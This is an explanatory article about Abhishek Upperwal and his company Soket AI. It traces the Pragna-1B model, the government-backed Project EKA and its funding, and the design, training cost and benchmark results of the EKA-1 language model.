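# Abhishek Upperwal, founder of Soket AI Labs and leader of Project EKA

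## Who is Abhishek Upperwal, and how did he come to build language models?

Abhishek Upperwal is an Indian engineer and the founder and chief executive of Soket AI, a Bengaluru company that trains large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. The company was previously called Soket Labs and Soket AI Labs. Upperwal is also the principal investigator leading Project EKA, a government-backed programme to build large AI models in India. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (1 December 2026) reported that the government's AI programme had led a $27 million investment in Soket, and that Soket had released EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model it designed and trained in India.

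Upperwal trained in large-scale computing rather than in language. He holds a master's degree in computational data science from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. His conference biography, Analytics India Magazine's *Abhishek Upperwal*, lists his specialisms as high-performance computing, distributed systems and large-scale model training. The IISc degree now takes 24 months, including twelve for a dissertation project, according to IISc's *M.Tech.(CDS) Course Degree Admissions, 2026*. High-performance computing means splitting one big calculation across many processors, and people who work on distributed systems try to keep many machines in step when some are slow or fail. Training a large language model relies heavily on both, because no single chip can do the work in a reasonable time.

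### From city data to language models

Before he turned to AI models, Upperwal worked with India's Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs on its Smart Cities project, where he handled a lot of diverse data, according to a 2024 Analytics India Magazine interview, *Soket AI Labs Becomes the First Indian Startup to Build Solutions*. The ministry planned to develop 100 smart cities, at an expected cost of about $30 billion over five years.

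He founded Soket in 2019 to build a decentralised data exchange for smart cities. A city's bus trackers, air-quality monitors and traffic cameras usually belong to different departments and contractors, who store their readings in different formats. Someone who wants to build a route planner has to find each owner and negotiate with each. On an exchange, owners list their data in a shared catalogue with a licence, and users who accept the licence receive the data in a common format. IoT Australia (2019) described such a marketplace, in which a blockchain, a record that many parties hold in common, stores the agreements so that the parties can settle disputes later. "Decentralised" means that no single company has to keep the register or hold everybody's data.

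IUDX's white paper *The India Urban Data Exchange* (2021) proposed that a consortium of public and private bodies create and maintain a platform similar to Soket's for the Smart Cities programme. A startup in this market therefore faced a rival with official backing, though Upperwal has given a different reason for leaving the market.

That reason was a visit to India in June 2023 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At an event in Delhi, the investor Rajan Anandan asked him whether a small Indian team with about 10 million dollars could build a serious foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. Altman answered that competing with OpenAI at this was hopeless, and that it was the audience's job to try anyway. The remark annoyed many people in the Indian technology industry. Analytics India Magazine credits the visit with motivating Upperwal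 and his team to build the best AI models in the country. It doesn't mention any particular remark, so the link to this one is a guess, though a natural one.

### How Soket built Pragna-1B

Soket launched Pragna-1B on 1 May 2024, according to Indian Startup News' *AI research firm Soket AI Labs partners with Google Cloud*. The model works in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and English, and is small and simple enough to show how a language model works.

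A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Pragna-1B has 1.25 billion of them. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Soket did this with about 150 billion tokens. Pragna-1B has 22 layers, which perform the same sort of calculation one after another, each with different parameters. Its context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of English.

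Soket then put the parameters on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Pragna-1B is therefore an open-weights model, which anyone may download and run. Most of the press coverage called it "open source", which suggests more openness than that. Soket trained the model on its proprietary platform, GenAI Studio. It also left the training procedure as "To be added" and the section on risks blank in Soket AI Labs' *Pragna-1b*, the model card that documents it for users. The weights listed in Soket Labs' *pragna-1b* take up 2.51 gigabytes, which at two bytes per parameter comes to 1.25 billion parameters, consistent with the stated size. The account that uploaded them is named "upperwal", so the founder seems to have done some of this work himself.

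Upperwal first tried transfer learning, which is cheaper than training a model from scratch. In this method, a developer takes a model that already works in English and continues training it in another language, hoping that much of what it has learned will carry over. Upperwal used TinyLlama, a free English model with 1.1 billion parameters and the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. He told Analytics India Magazine that the approach did not work as efficiently for Indian languages as he had expected, and the team decided to pretrain its own model.

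Upperwal published no measurements of that failed attempt, but the tokenizer is a plausible cause. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, few of them in Indian scripts. If a letter has no entry, the tokenizer splits it into the raw bytes that computers use to store it. *Paramanu* (Niyogi, Gaussier and Bhattacharya, 2024) shows this with the Assamese for "India is my motherland". Llama 2's tokenizer uses three tokens for the first letter alone, while a tokenizer built for Indian languages uses one for the whole first word. Every extra token takes computing time and uses up part of the context length. The model also has to learn first how bytes combine into letters and words.

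Other teams have found the same thing with numbers. BharatGen, another Indian model-building project, compared tokenizers by fertility, the average number of tokens per word, in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025). Those of Llama and of Qwen, a Chinese model family, needed far more tokens than BharatGen's own, with the widest gaps in Odia, Kannada and Malayalam. (BharatGen then trained PARAM-1 with somebody else's tokenizer, so a bad tokenizer evidently isn't the only thing a developer worries about.)

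Soket addressed this by training a separate tokenizer for each language and merging them. Pragna-1B uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, turns the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the text is mostly English, nearly all the new tokens come from English pairs. Upperwal said the dominant language ends up "best compressed" and the others suffer. When each language has its own tokenizer, it doesn't compete with English for places in the vocabulary. The merged vocabulary has 69,632 entries.

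Accounts differ on whether this tokenizer was new or an extension of Llama 2's, but Soket's own descriptions better support the view that it was new. Upperwal spoke of training a tokenizer for each language, and a Soket AI Labs dataset page refers to "our Indic tokenizer we created". Neither phrase quite rules out that Llama 2's vocabulary supplied the English part of the merged tokenizer. Extending an existing tokenizer was common at the time. Analytics India Magazine reported that the developers of a Kannada version of Llama trained a Kannada tokenizer with 20,000 entries and merged it into Llama 2's, for a total of about 48,000. Soket's tokenizer file is public, so anyone can check whether it contains all 32,000 of Llama 2's entries.

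The tokenizer seems to have worked for Indian languages. The dataset page gives token counts for the same set of articles in seven languages. The English text comes to 197.7 million tokens. Kannada takes only 3% more, Gujarati 4%, Urdu 5%, Hindi 15% and Tamil 18%. Bengali takes 46% more, even though it is one of the model's four languages and Kannada, Urdu and Tamil are not. The counts may be close partly because the tokenizer is mediocre at English. Still, all six Indian languages take far fewer tokens than they would if the tokenizer fell back on bytes.

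The large vocabulary takes up nearly a quarter of the model's parameters. The model stores 2,048 numbers per entry for input and another 2,048 for output, about 285 million in total. The extra vocabulary accounts for almost exactly the 150 million or so parameters that Pragna-1B has over TinyLlama. The layers between input and output are the same size in both models.

### The data and the bill

"The only thing lacking for Indic language models is the availability of data," Upperwal told Analytics India Magazine. To create more, Soket translated about 6.3 million English Wikipedia articles into Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil, Kannada and Urdu for a dataset called Bhasha-Wiki, using IndicTrans2, a translation model from the Indian research lab AI4Bharat. Soket Labs' *bhasha-wiki* has seven parts of equal length, one of which is the English original, so about 38 million of its articles are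 translations. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, reported 44.1 million articles and 45.1 billion tokens in Indian languages, wrongly counting the English originals as translations. The parts are labelled with the date of the Wikipedia copy, 1 November 2023, which fits Upperwal's statement that the model took six months.

Soket also selected the roughly 200,000 articles about India, first by keyword and then with a small trained classifier, and released them separately as Bhasha-Wiki-Indic. The aim was to teach the model about the country as well as its languages. Translated Wikipedia is a cheap source of clean factual text in Gujarati, but a model trained on it also learns the machine translator's phrasing and mistakes.

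Bhasha-Wiki can't have supplied most of Pragna-1B's 150 billion training tokens. The model covers only three of the dataset's six Indian languages, and those three would account for somewhat over 20 billion tokens. Upperwal said in an interview that the training tokens were all fresh and in Indian languages, which is hard to reconcile with a model that also writes English. A secondary account, *Soket AI Partners Google Cloud To Launch Multilingual AI Model* (2024), lists SlimPajama, a mostly English collection, among the training data. The article makes a large error elsewhere, giving mBERT 137 billion parameters when it has fewer than 200 million, but its inclusion of English data is more plausible than Upperwal's description.

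The training took close to 8,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips, so 64 chips would have needed a little over five days. That figure is plausible. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations for 1.25 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. To finish in 8,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have to average about an eighth of its rated peak speed. A well-tuned run can be several times faster, so the total may include some failed attempts.

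According to Upperwal's biography, the budget was 100,000 dollars, a hundredth of the sum in the question to Altman. Cloud companies charged roughly two to four dollars an hour for an A100 at the time, so the chips for the training run would have cost between 16,000 and 32,000 dollars. That would have left a reasonable sum for the other experiments and for translating Wikipedia six times.

### How good was it?

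Soket's model was not very capable, even for 2024. Soket published the benchmark scores itself, and the Hindi ones are the most informative. ARC consists of school science questions, split into an easy set and a harder one, while HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a short passage. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 0.25.

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Hindi average |
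|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragna-1B | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| OpenHathi-7B | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

When Pragna-1B launched, Analytics India Magazine wrote that it matched larger models with 7 billion parameters. That claim could have come from its tie with Llama 2, shown in the table, but Llama 2 had little ability in Hindi, and both models scored just above guessing. Gemma, Google's open model of the same period, scored much higher. OpenHathi is a more interesting comparison because the Indian startup Sarvam AI made it by adapting Llama 2 to Hindi, the approach Upperwal had given up on. It did better than Pragna-1B on all three tests, but it is also more than five times as large, so this doesn't show that he chose wrongly. AI4Bharat's researchers found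 that models adapted this way wrote Indian languages reasonably well but fell short on facts.

In English, Pragna-1B averaged 0.34, against 0.37 for the chat version of TinyLlama. It scored 0.27 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would score about 0.25, and zero on a set of school arithmetic problems. Soket published no Bengali results. One of the sample outputs Soket chose for the model card describes Mao Zedong visiting India in 1959 and being killed by Chinese soldiers a year later. The passage is false but fluent, which was about as much as anyone could expect from a model this size.

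Upperwal's claim was more modest than the magazine's. In a statement to BW Businessworld, he called the performance comparable to that of "similar category models", which is fair if the category means models with about a billion parameters.

The coverage also called Pragna-1B India's first open-source multilingual model, which is wrong if taken literally. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025), a study of tokenizers, cites three earlier efforts: AI4Bharat's IndicNLPSuite of 2020, which came with multilingual models for Indian languages, Google's MuRIL of 2021, and IndicBART, which could generate text as well as analyse it. All were open to download well before 2024. None of them is a decoder-only model, the design behind ChatGPT, which only predicts the next token, so one could narrow the claim to that design. But Niyogi and colleagues also trained a family of decoder-only models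 from scratch for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, and first described their work in January 2024, though each model covered a single language. Pragna-1B may well have been the first open, decoder-only model that an Indian company pretrained from scratch on several Indian languages at once, but so many conditions make that a minor distinction.

### Who helped

Soket's early backers mostly gave it access to computers. Google Cloud provided infrastructure for the pretraining, and Upperwal called the partnership "pivotal". The two companies also planned to list Soket's developer platform on Google's cloud marketplace and to add the Pragna models to Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. The announcement came about two weeks after the launch, and CIOTechOutlook's *Soket AI Labs and Google Cloud Team up To Promote Pragna-1B Model* (2024) reported it on 16 May.

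Soket also belonged to NVIDIA Inception and AWS Activate, startup programmes run by the chipmaker and Amazon's cloud business, and used them to get computing power for training. Nasscom, India's software trade association, accepted Soket into a programme for founders of generative AI companies. Another early supporter, the government's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), gave it access to a GPU cluster in Pune.

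In 2024, Upperwal told Analytics India Magazine that he wanted to "converge towards AGI", meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, starting from small models. He said keeping them small was "absolutely critical". EKA-1, with 26.3 billion parameters, is 21 times the size of Pragna-1B.

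## What is Project EKA, and who builds and pays for it?

Project EKA, whose name is Sanskrit for "one", first appeared in public as a sign-up form called *Let's Build EKΛ*. Soket had put it online by early April 2025, inviting researchers, engineers, institutions and companies to help build a "frontier foundation model" for India that could compete with the best in the world. The form's opening page gave no model size, budget or timetable.

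Macgence, a partner company that sells training data, wrote in an undated blog post that the project aimed to build models that work across India's languages and to reduce dependence on foreign AI. It also promised a "build-in-public" approach, in which Soket would release the weights, datasets and research findings. The post is marketing, and it describes EKA systems as already improving healthcare and farming without naming any. More usefully, it lists participants: Mayank Singh of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Gandhinagar, Soma Dhavala of IIT Jammu, Gaurav Gupta of Kean University, and Macgence's own Harshul Arora.

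Macgence's job was to supply datasets and labelled examples, and to help with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones raters prefer. The released model wasn't trained this way, as Soket's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes only fine-tuning on example answers. Coverage of the project's 2026 funding doesn't mention Dhavala, Gupta or Arora, so it is hard to tell how much they did.

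Upperwal is both principal investigator and chief executive. A principal investigator normally directs the scientific work and answers to the funder for it, while a chief executive has to find money and customers.

The project's aims have changed. In May 2025 the plan was a model for India's many languages, with uses in defence, healthcare and education. Upperwal's later biography from Analytics India Magazine puts mathematics, code and reasoning first, and lists national security, banking, law and the IT industry as the users. These customers have more money than schools and often have better reasons to keep their data in-house. In Financial Express' *IT firms eye Soket's artificial intelligence model* (2026), Upperwal described coding for India's large IT services companies as a key use, and said several of them were looking at domestic models.

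### The IndiaAI Mission

Project EKA relies on the IndiaAI Mission, a $1.2 billion programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Until 2025, influential people in Indian technology doubted that the country should build large models. QOSHE's *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* (2025), reprinted from the business site Inc42, quotes Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani telling Indians to leave that to "the big boys" in Silicon Valley. He suggested that India use their models to generate training data for small ones of its own.

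The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the argument in January 2025 by releasing R1, a model it had reportedly trained for under $6 million, not counting earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that MeitY called for proposals to build foundation models ten days after R1 came out, and received 67.

The mission mainly gives developers computing time. It signs up private cloud companies, such as Yotta and Tata Communications, to supply a shared pool of chips for startups and researchers. The pool had about 19,000 GPUs after the first round, including 13,000 NVIDIA H100s, and 34,000 by the end of May 2025. The mission also runs AIKosh, a public library of datasets.

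The government chose Sarvam AI first, in April 2025, with a plan for a 70-billion-parameter model. Financial Express' *After Sarvam, three more startups join India AI mission* (2025) reported that the government added Soket, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai on 30 May. Gnani.ai was to build a 14-billion-parameter voice model. Gan.ai was to build a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model, according to Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt*. Soket proposed the largest model of the four, an open one with 120 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times the size of Pragna-1B.

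The IndiaAI Mission selected Soket early and has since widened the programme to 12 organisations. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* gives a later count of more than 500 submissions, 43 of them for large language models.

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the three new teams must be "among the top five in the world" in whatever sector they choose, according to Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI*. Nobody can tell whether a team has met this target without an agreed ranking.

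### When did Mayank Singh become a co-founder?

Singh is a computer scientist with a doctorate from IIT Kharagpur who leads a research group on Indian language models at IIT Gandhinagar. The group built Ganga, a family of small models trained from scratch, and contributed Hindi and Gujarati text to BLOOM, a large open multilingual model released in 2022. Business Standard's *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026), a press release, lists him as Soket's co-founder and chief science officer. VCCircle's *Isomorph, Soket AI pocket early-stage funding* (2026) says that he and Upperwal founded the company in 2019.

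Earlier sources don't support that. Analytics India Magazine named only Upperwal as founder in 2024 and again in May 2025, when the government selected Soket. Macgence listed Singh among the outside experts. As late as 16 February 2026, when Soket held a session at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, OpenForge (2026), a government site, listed Upperwal as founder and chief executive and Singh only as a professor at IIT Gandhinagar. In a post that was online by early June, Singh signed as both professor and "Co-founder, Soket AI".

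So Singh probably worked on Project EKA as an academic partner from 2025 and took the co-founder title between February and June 2026. Startups often give that title to important people who join late. The summit listing may have left out a second job, in which case he took the title earlier, but 2019 still looks wrong.

The date matters a little because Singh has a role on each side of the partnership. IIT Gandhinagar leads the academic work, including data curation, while Soket trains the models and builds the infrastructure. Singh co-leads data curation and evaluation. His dual role means the institute's involvement isn't an independent check on Soket's results, though it isn't unusual for a professor to have a company.

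### The EKA corpus

The partnership's main public product before EKA-1 was a collection of training text, IIT Gandhinagar and Soket AI's *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025). The corpus, listed on AIKosh on 15 December 2025, takes up 458 gigabytes. It contains text in Indian languages and English from news media, government releases, educational and research publications, the open web, and specialist material on subjects such as farming and health. Each record consists of the text and an identifier for its source, so a user should be able to trace where a passage came from.

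The listing describes the corpus only as "multi-billion-token", but its file size allows a rough estimate. English text takes about four bytes per token. Letters in most Indian scripts take three bytes each, so a token from a good Indian tokenizer may take 12 or 15 bytes. That puts the corpus between 30 billion and 115 billion tokens, depending on the mix of languages. Even the upper figure is less than 2% of the 6.5 trillion tokens Soket used to train EKA-1, so most of the training text must have come from somewhere else.

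The partners' long-term goal is a dataset of several trillion tokens, with more dialects and eventually speech and images. Outside interest has been modest so far, with 127 downloads listed on AIKosh, but the corpus may matter more than that to the few teams that train models.

### What happened to the schedule?

In June 2025, Inc42 reported that Soket planned to have a 7-billion-parameter model in six months and the first version of the 120-billion-parameter model in twelve.

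| Model size (parameters) | Plan in June 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | About December 2025 | No sign of a release |
| 26 billion | Not in the plan | Announced 3 November 2026; weights released 1 December |
| 120 billion | About June 2026 | Planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
| 1 trillion | Not in the plan | Attempt planned for the second half of 2027 |

The early date was probably never realistic. The partners were still adding text to the corpus in October 2025, which would have left about two months to train and test the smaller model. In February 2026, Soket AI's *Inside India's Frontier Lab and Its Global South Impact* (2026) billed the company's summit session as the "first preview" of the project. Upperwal told Financial Express in March that the company was "now" building the 120-billion-parameter model. If Soket finishes it in early 2027, it will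 be seven to nine months late. That delay is fairly ordinary for a small team building a model so much larger than its last one, but open models improve quickly. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model of almost the same size, in August 2025.

The 7-billion-parameter model no longer seems to be part of the plan. Both Business Standard and Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026) call EKA-1 the first model under Project EKA, and it's the only EKA model that the AIKosh page links to. Soket may have trained the smaller model and kept it for internal use.

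More likely, EKA-1 replaced it. EKA-1 is a sparse model that uses only about 3.6 billion of its 26.3 billion parameters for each token. Processing a token therefore takes roughly half as much arithmetic as in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters. Soket could have switched to the larger design without needing more computing time. EKA-1 also fills the smaller model's expected role as a step towards a bigger one. Business Standard reported that Soket is already using EKA-1 to train a much larger model for mathematics, code and reasoning. One common way to do this is to have a smaller model write or filter training text for the larger one.

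### The $27 million round

A seed round is normally a young company's first substantial sale of shares, paid for in cash. *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, says that most of Soket's round came from the government as computing and storage rather than cash, worth about $21 million, and that private investors provided $6 million.

The item doesn't name its source, but the split fits the better-documented figures. Pennant Technologies, which makes software for banks, announced in November that it was investing $2 million and that Bajaj Finance, a large Indian lender, was also investing, for a combined $4 million. That leaves about $2 million for the other private investors, Finvolve and India Accelerator. Singh has also put the whole EKA project at more than 175 crore (1.75 billion) rupees, or roughly $20 million, which is close to the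 government's share.

That match suggests that much of the $21 million isn't new. The government promised Soket support in May 2025, and the *EKA-1 Technical Report* credits the IndiaAI Mission with funding a model that was finished before the round was announced. The "lead investment" may largely be the 2025 award, converted to dollars and counted with the new private money. Neither Business Standard nor Evertiq says whether the government has a stake, or how large it is.

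The support is still substantial. According to CFi.CN, Soket can use 1,536 H100s, about one in 22 of the GPUs the mission had lined up by May 2025. Pragna-1B took 8,000 GPU-hours, which these chips would supply in a little over five hours. At $2 per chip per hour, $21 million would rent all of them for about nine months.

EKA-1 should have needed only a small part of that. By the same estimate as for Pragna-1B, but counting only the active parameters, its pretraining took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which 1,536 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed could finish in about four days. Failed runs and experiments would add to this, perhaps several times over. A 120-billion-parameter model that used every parameter for every token would take the same chips nearly eight months to train on the 13 trillion tokens Soket says it has collected. The plan for early 2027 would be much more plausible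 with a sparse design like EKA-1's.

Private money was harder to find. CFi.CN reports that Soket spent two years asking venture capitalists to fund a foundation model. Most preferred companies that build applications on existing models, and had little confidence in large models from India. Those who did want to back such models mostly chose Sarvam. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) says the company received $345 million of the $399 million that Indian-language AI startups had raised that year by late October. Soket's $6 million is far less, but it should last a company of about 20 people a fairly long time if the state keeps paying for the chips. Even at $100,000 each, salaries would total $2 million a year.

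Soket had no paying customers as of December 2026, although it was working with organisations in defence, banking and financial technology. Pennant looks like one of its best prospects for a paying customer. In the announcement carried by Business Standard, the two companies say they intend to jointly develop language models for banks and AI agents for identity checks, debt collection, compliance and fraud detection. Pennant wants models that banks can run on their own machines, and it already sells banks the software the models would go into. The announcement describes joint development but does not mention what Pennant will pay to use the results.

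The company is in talks to raise more than $200 million, according to CFi.CN. That would be over 30 times what private investors put into the last round.

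## What is EKA-1, and how well does it perform?

EKA-1 is an open-weights language model for mathematics, code, reasoning and Indian languages. The IT ministry announced it on 3 November 2026, along with two smaller models from another Bengaluru company, ZenteiQ. According to Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026), the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the models' main attraction was that companies can run them on air-gapped machines, which are cut off from outside networks. Krishnan also said the public could get the models through AIKosh, but Soket did not launch the open-weights version of EKA-1 until 1 December, four weeks later.

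CFi.CN reports that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, like Pragna-1B, takes up 25 gigabytes and runs on a MacBook with an M3 chip. At the usual two bytes per parameter it would take up about 53 gigabytes, so the 25-gigabyte version is probably compressed to about one byte per parameter. Even that is more than the basic M3 chip's maximum memory of 24 gigabytes, so the model would need one of the more expensive M3 MacBooks.

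### How the model works

According to the *EKA-1 Technical Report*, the model has 52 layers, of which 23 are Mamba-2, 23 are mixture-of-experts and 6 are attention. Each token passes through the layers as a long list of numbers.

Attention is the standard way for a model to use earlier text. An attention layer stores a record of every token so far, compares each new token with all of those records, and draws information from the relevant ones. If an account number appears on page one and a question about it on page twenty, attention can retrieve the exact digits. But this store, called the key–value cache, grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. EKA-1 limits the cache's size by having few attention layers and by compressing each token's record in those layers to 320 numbers, a technique called multi-head latent attention.

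A Mamba-2 layer updates a fixed-size block of numbers with each token instead of keeping a separate record of every token, so the sixty-thousandth token takes no more computation to process than the hundredth. A fixed-size memory loses some detail, so the design keeps six attention layers for precise retrieval.

The mixture-of-experts layers hold most of the parameters. They process each token separately, unlike the attention and Mamba-2 layers, which carry information between tokens. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends the token to 6 of them. The name is a bit misleading, since nobody assigns the experts subjects; they and the router develop together in training. EKA-1 also halves the length of each token's list of numbers before it reaches the experts, which reduces the computation each expert needs.

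Most experts are therefore inactive for any given token, so EKA-1 uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. A machine running it still needs enough memory for all 26.3 billion.

In its report, Soket describes its contribution as combining and tuning these existing parts, and pairing them with a tokenizer and data built for Indian languages. The layout is also closer to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, than the press phrase "designed and trained from scratch" suggests. Both models have the same number of each type of layer and send each token to 6 of 128 experts. Soket changed the attention, the size of the experts' inputs and the tokenizer, so EKA-1 is very unlikely to be Nvidia's model with some extra training. Starting from a layout that already worked seems sensible for a team of 20.

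Other national projects use similar designs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* presents Soofi S, a hybrid of Mamba and attention with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Benki, 2026) describes one of about the same size from Gnani.ai, which the Indian government selected alongside Soket.

### What the small memory is good for

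Soket reports that EKA-1 needs about 0.26 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) to keep track of a text of 65,536 tokens, its maximum. This is consistent with the model's design, in which six attention layers each store 320 numbers per token. For a text of maximum length, that is about 126 million numbers, which take up 0.23 GiB at two bytes each. The fixed memory of the Mamba-2 layers accounts for the rest, roughly a megabyte per layer.

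Llama 3 8B, a conventional model from 2024, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. It would need 8 GiB for the same length of text, about 30 times as much.

This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent reads files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. All of that text stays in its context, so a single job easily reaches tens of thousands of tokens. Running 100 such jobs at once, each at full length, would need 26 GiB of memory with EKA-1 and 800 GiB with Llama 3's design, compared with the 80 gigabytes available on an H100 chip.

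The limit of 65,536 tokens is itself rather low for agents, though. Nvidia built Nemotron 3 Nano to accept up to a million.

### Training

Soket pretrained EKA-1 on 6.5 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as for Pragna-1B, in passages of about 4,000 tokens. It then extended the context in two stages, using more long documents, whole code repositories and worked reasoning. Only the six attention layers explicitly encode each token's position, so those were the only layers Soket had to adapt.

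The press reports give 7.5 trillion tokens instead. The two extra stages probably account for the difference of a trillion. Either figure is small for this type of model. Soofi S, for example, was pretrained on about 27 trillion tokens. More text usually improves a model of a given size, so EKA-1 started at a disadvantage that clever design could only partly make up for.

The final run took about 794,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 896 H100s, or 37 days if all of them ran throughout. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.6 million.

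That is a surprisingly large number of hours. Pretraining needed only about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, so the chips averaged about 5% of their peak speed. At 30%, which is reasonable for an ordinary model, the run would have taken about 130,000 GPU-hours. The operation count leaves out the two later stages and some of the work in the Mamba-2 and attention layers. Sparse models are also harder to run efficiently, because chips often sit idle while tokens travel to experts stored on other chips. But these factors may not explain all of the sixfold gap, and the gap will matter more for the next model. If Soket's 120-billion-parameter model has the same share of active parameters and is trained on 6.5 trillion tokens at the same efficiency, it will occupy all 1,536 of the company's H100s for over three months.

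After pretraining, Soket taught EKA-1 to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Most competing models have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Soket hasn't finished the reinforcement learning stage, and says it will add results for agent tasks and safety afterwards.

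### The tokenizer and the language count

EKA-1's tokenizer uses the unigram method, which starts with a very large list of possible pieces of text and repeatedly removes those that help least in encoding the training text. Pragna-1B's tokenizer instead built its vocabulary up from small pieces. Soket trained more than 200 candidate tokenizers for EKA-1 on a mix of Indian languages, English, code and mathematics, and chose between them by counting the tokens each produced on text not used to train them. The chosen tokenizer has about 256,000 entries, nearly four times as many as Pragna-1B's.

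On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, EKA-1's tokenizer produces 69% fewer tokens than the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. The same context therefore holds about three times as much text, and the model takes about a third as many steps to write an answer. Sarvam-105B, the larger of the two models Sarvam launched in February 2026, is a more demanding comparison, and EKA-1 uses only 5% fewer tokens than it does. EKA-1's tokenizer also comes within about 3% of the best on English and 5% on code, and is the most efficient of those Soket tested on mathematics.

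A developer can get some of this saving by extending an existing tokenizer. Benki reports that Gnani.ai added 32,000 entries to one and cut the average number of tokens per word in Indian languages by 38.6%.

EKA-1's training data cover 39 natural languages and 100 programming languages. Business Standard's description, "over 100 languages, including Indian, global and programming languages", is accurate but easy to misread. Webindia123 did misread it, reporting more than 100 Indian and international languages plus programming languages. Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) more usefully described EKA-1 as covering English and all 22 languages scheduled in India's constitution.

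### How it compares with similar models

Soket compared EKA-1 with seven open-weights models of similar size. One is Sarvam-30B, and the other six come from OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Google, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | EKA-1 | Sarvam-30B | Gemma 4 26B | Best of the eight | EKA-1's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 80.5 | 69.9 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 5 |
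| MILU | Exam questions in Indian languages | 49.9 | 48.3 | 69.6 | 72.6 | 4 |
| XQuAD-IN | Questions about a passage, Indian languages | 86.0 | 62.6 | 89.7 | 90.2 | 4 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 82.7 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 6 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 72.6 | 77.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 8 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 95.1 | 84.8 | 34.8 | 95.1 | 1 |
| HumanEval+ | The same, with stricter checks | 89.6 | 78.0 | 33.5 | 89.6 | 1 |
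| MBPP | Short Python functions | 89.9 | 92.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 6 |
| MBPP+ | The same, with stricter checks | 75.1 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 8 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 92.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 7 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 92.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 7 |

EKA-1 is competitive with other models of its size, but mostly ranks towards the bottom of the group. It performs far better than Pragna-1B, which scored zero on school arithmetic.

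The MILU result is the most disappointing one for a model built for India. EKA-1 ranked fourth of eight models, but five of the eight scored between 45 and 50, and EKA-1 is only 0.6 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Meta's Muse-Glimmer and Google's Gemma 4 are about 20 points ahead of EKA-1. A good tokenizer reduces the computation needed to process Indian languages, but it doesn't make up for facts missing from the training data.

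Foreign companies are also investing in those data. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used a Gemma model to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens. That is over two-fifths of the number of tokens in EKA-1's whole pretraining run. Soket's comparison includes Nvidia's older Nemotron 3 Nano but none of the 3.5 models. Nvidia says other developers can use the translated text, which could help Soket.

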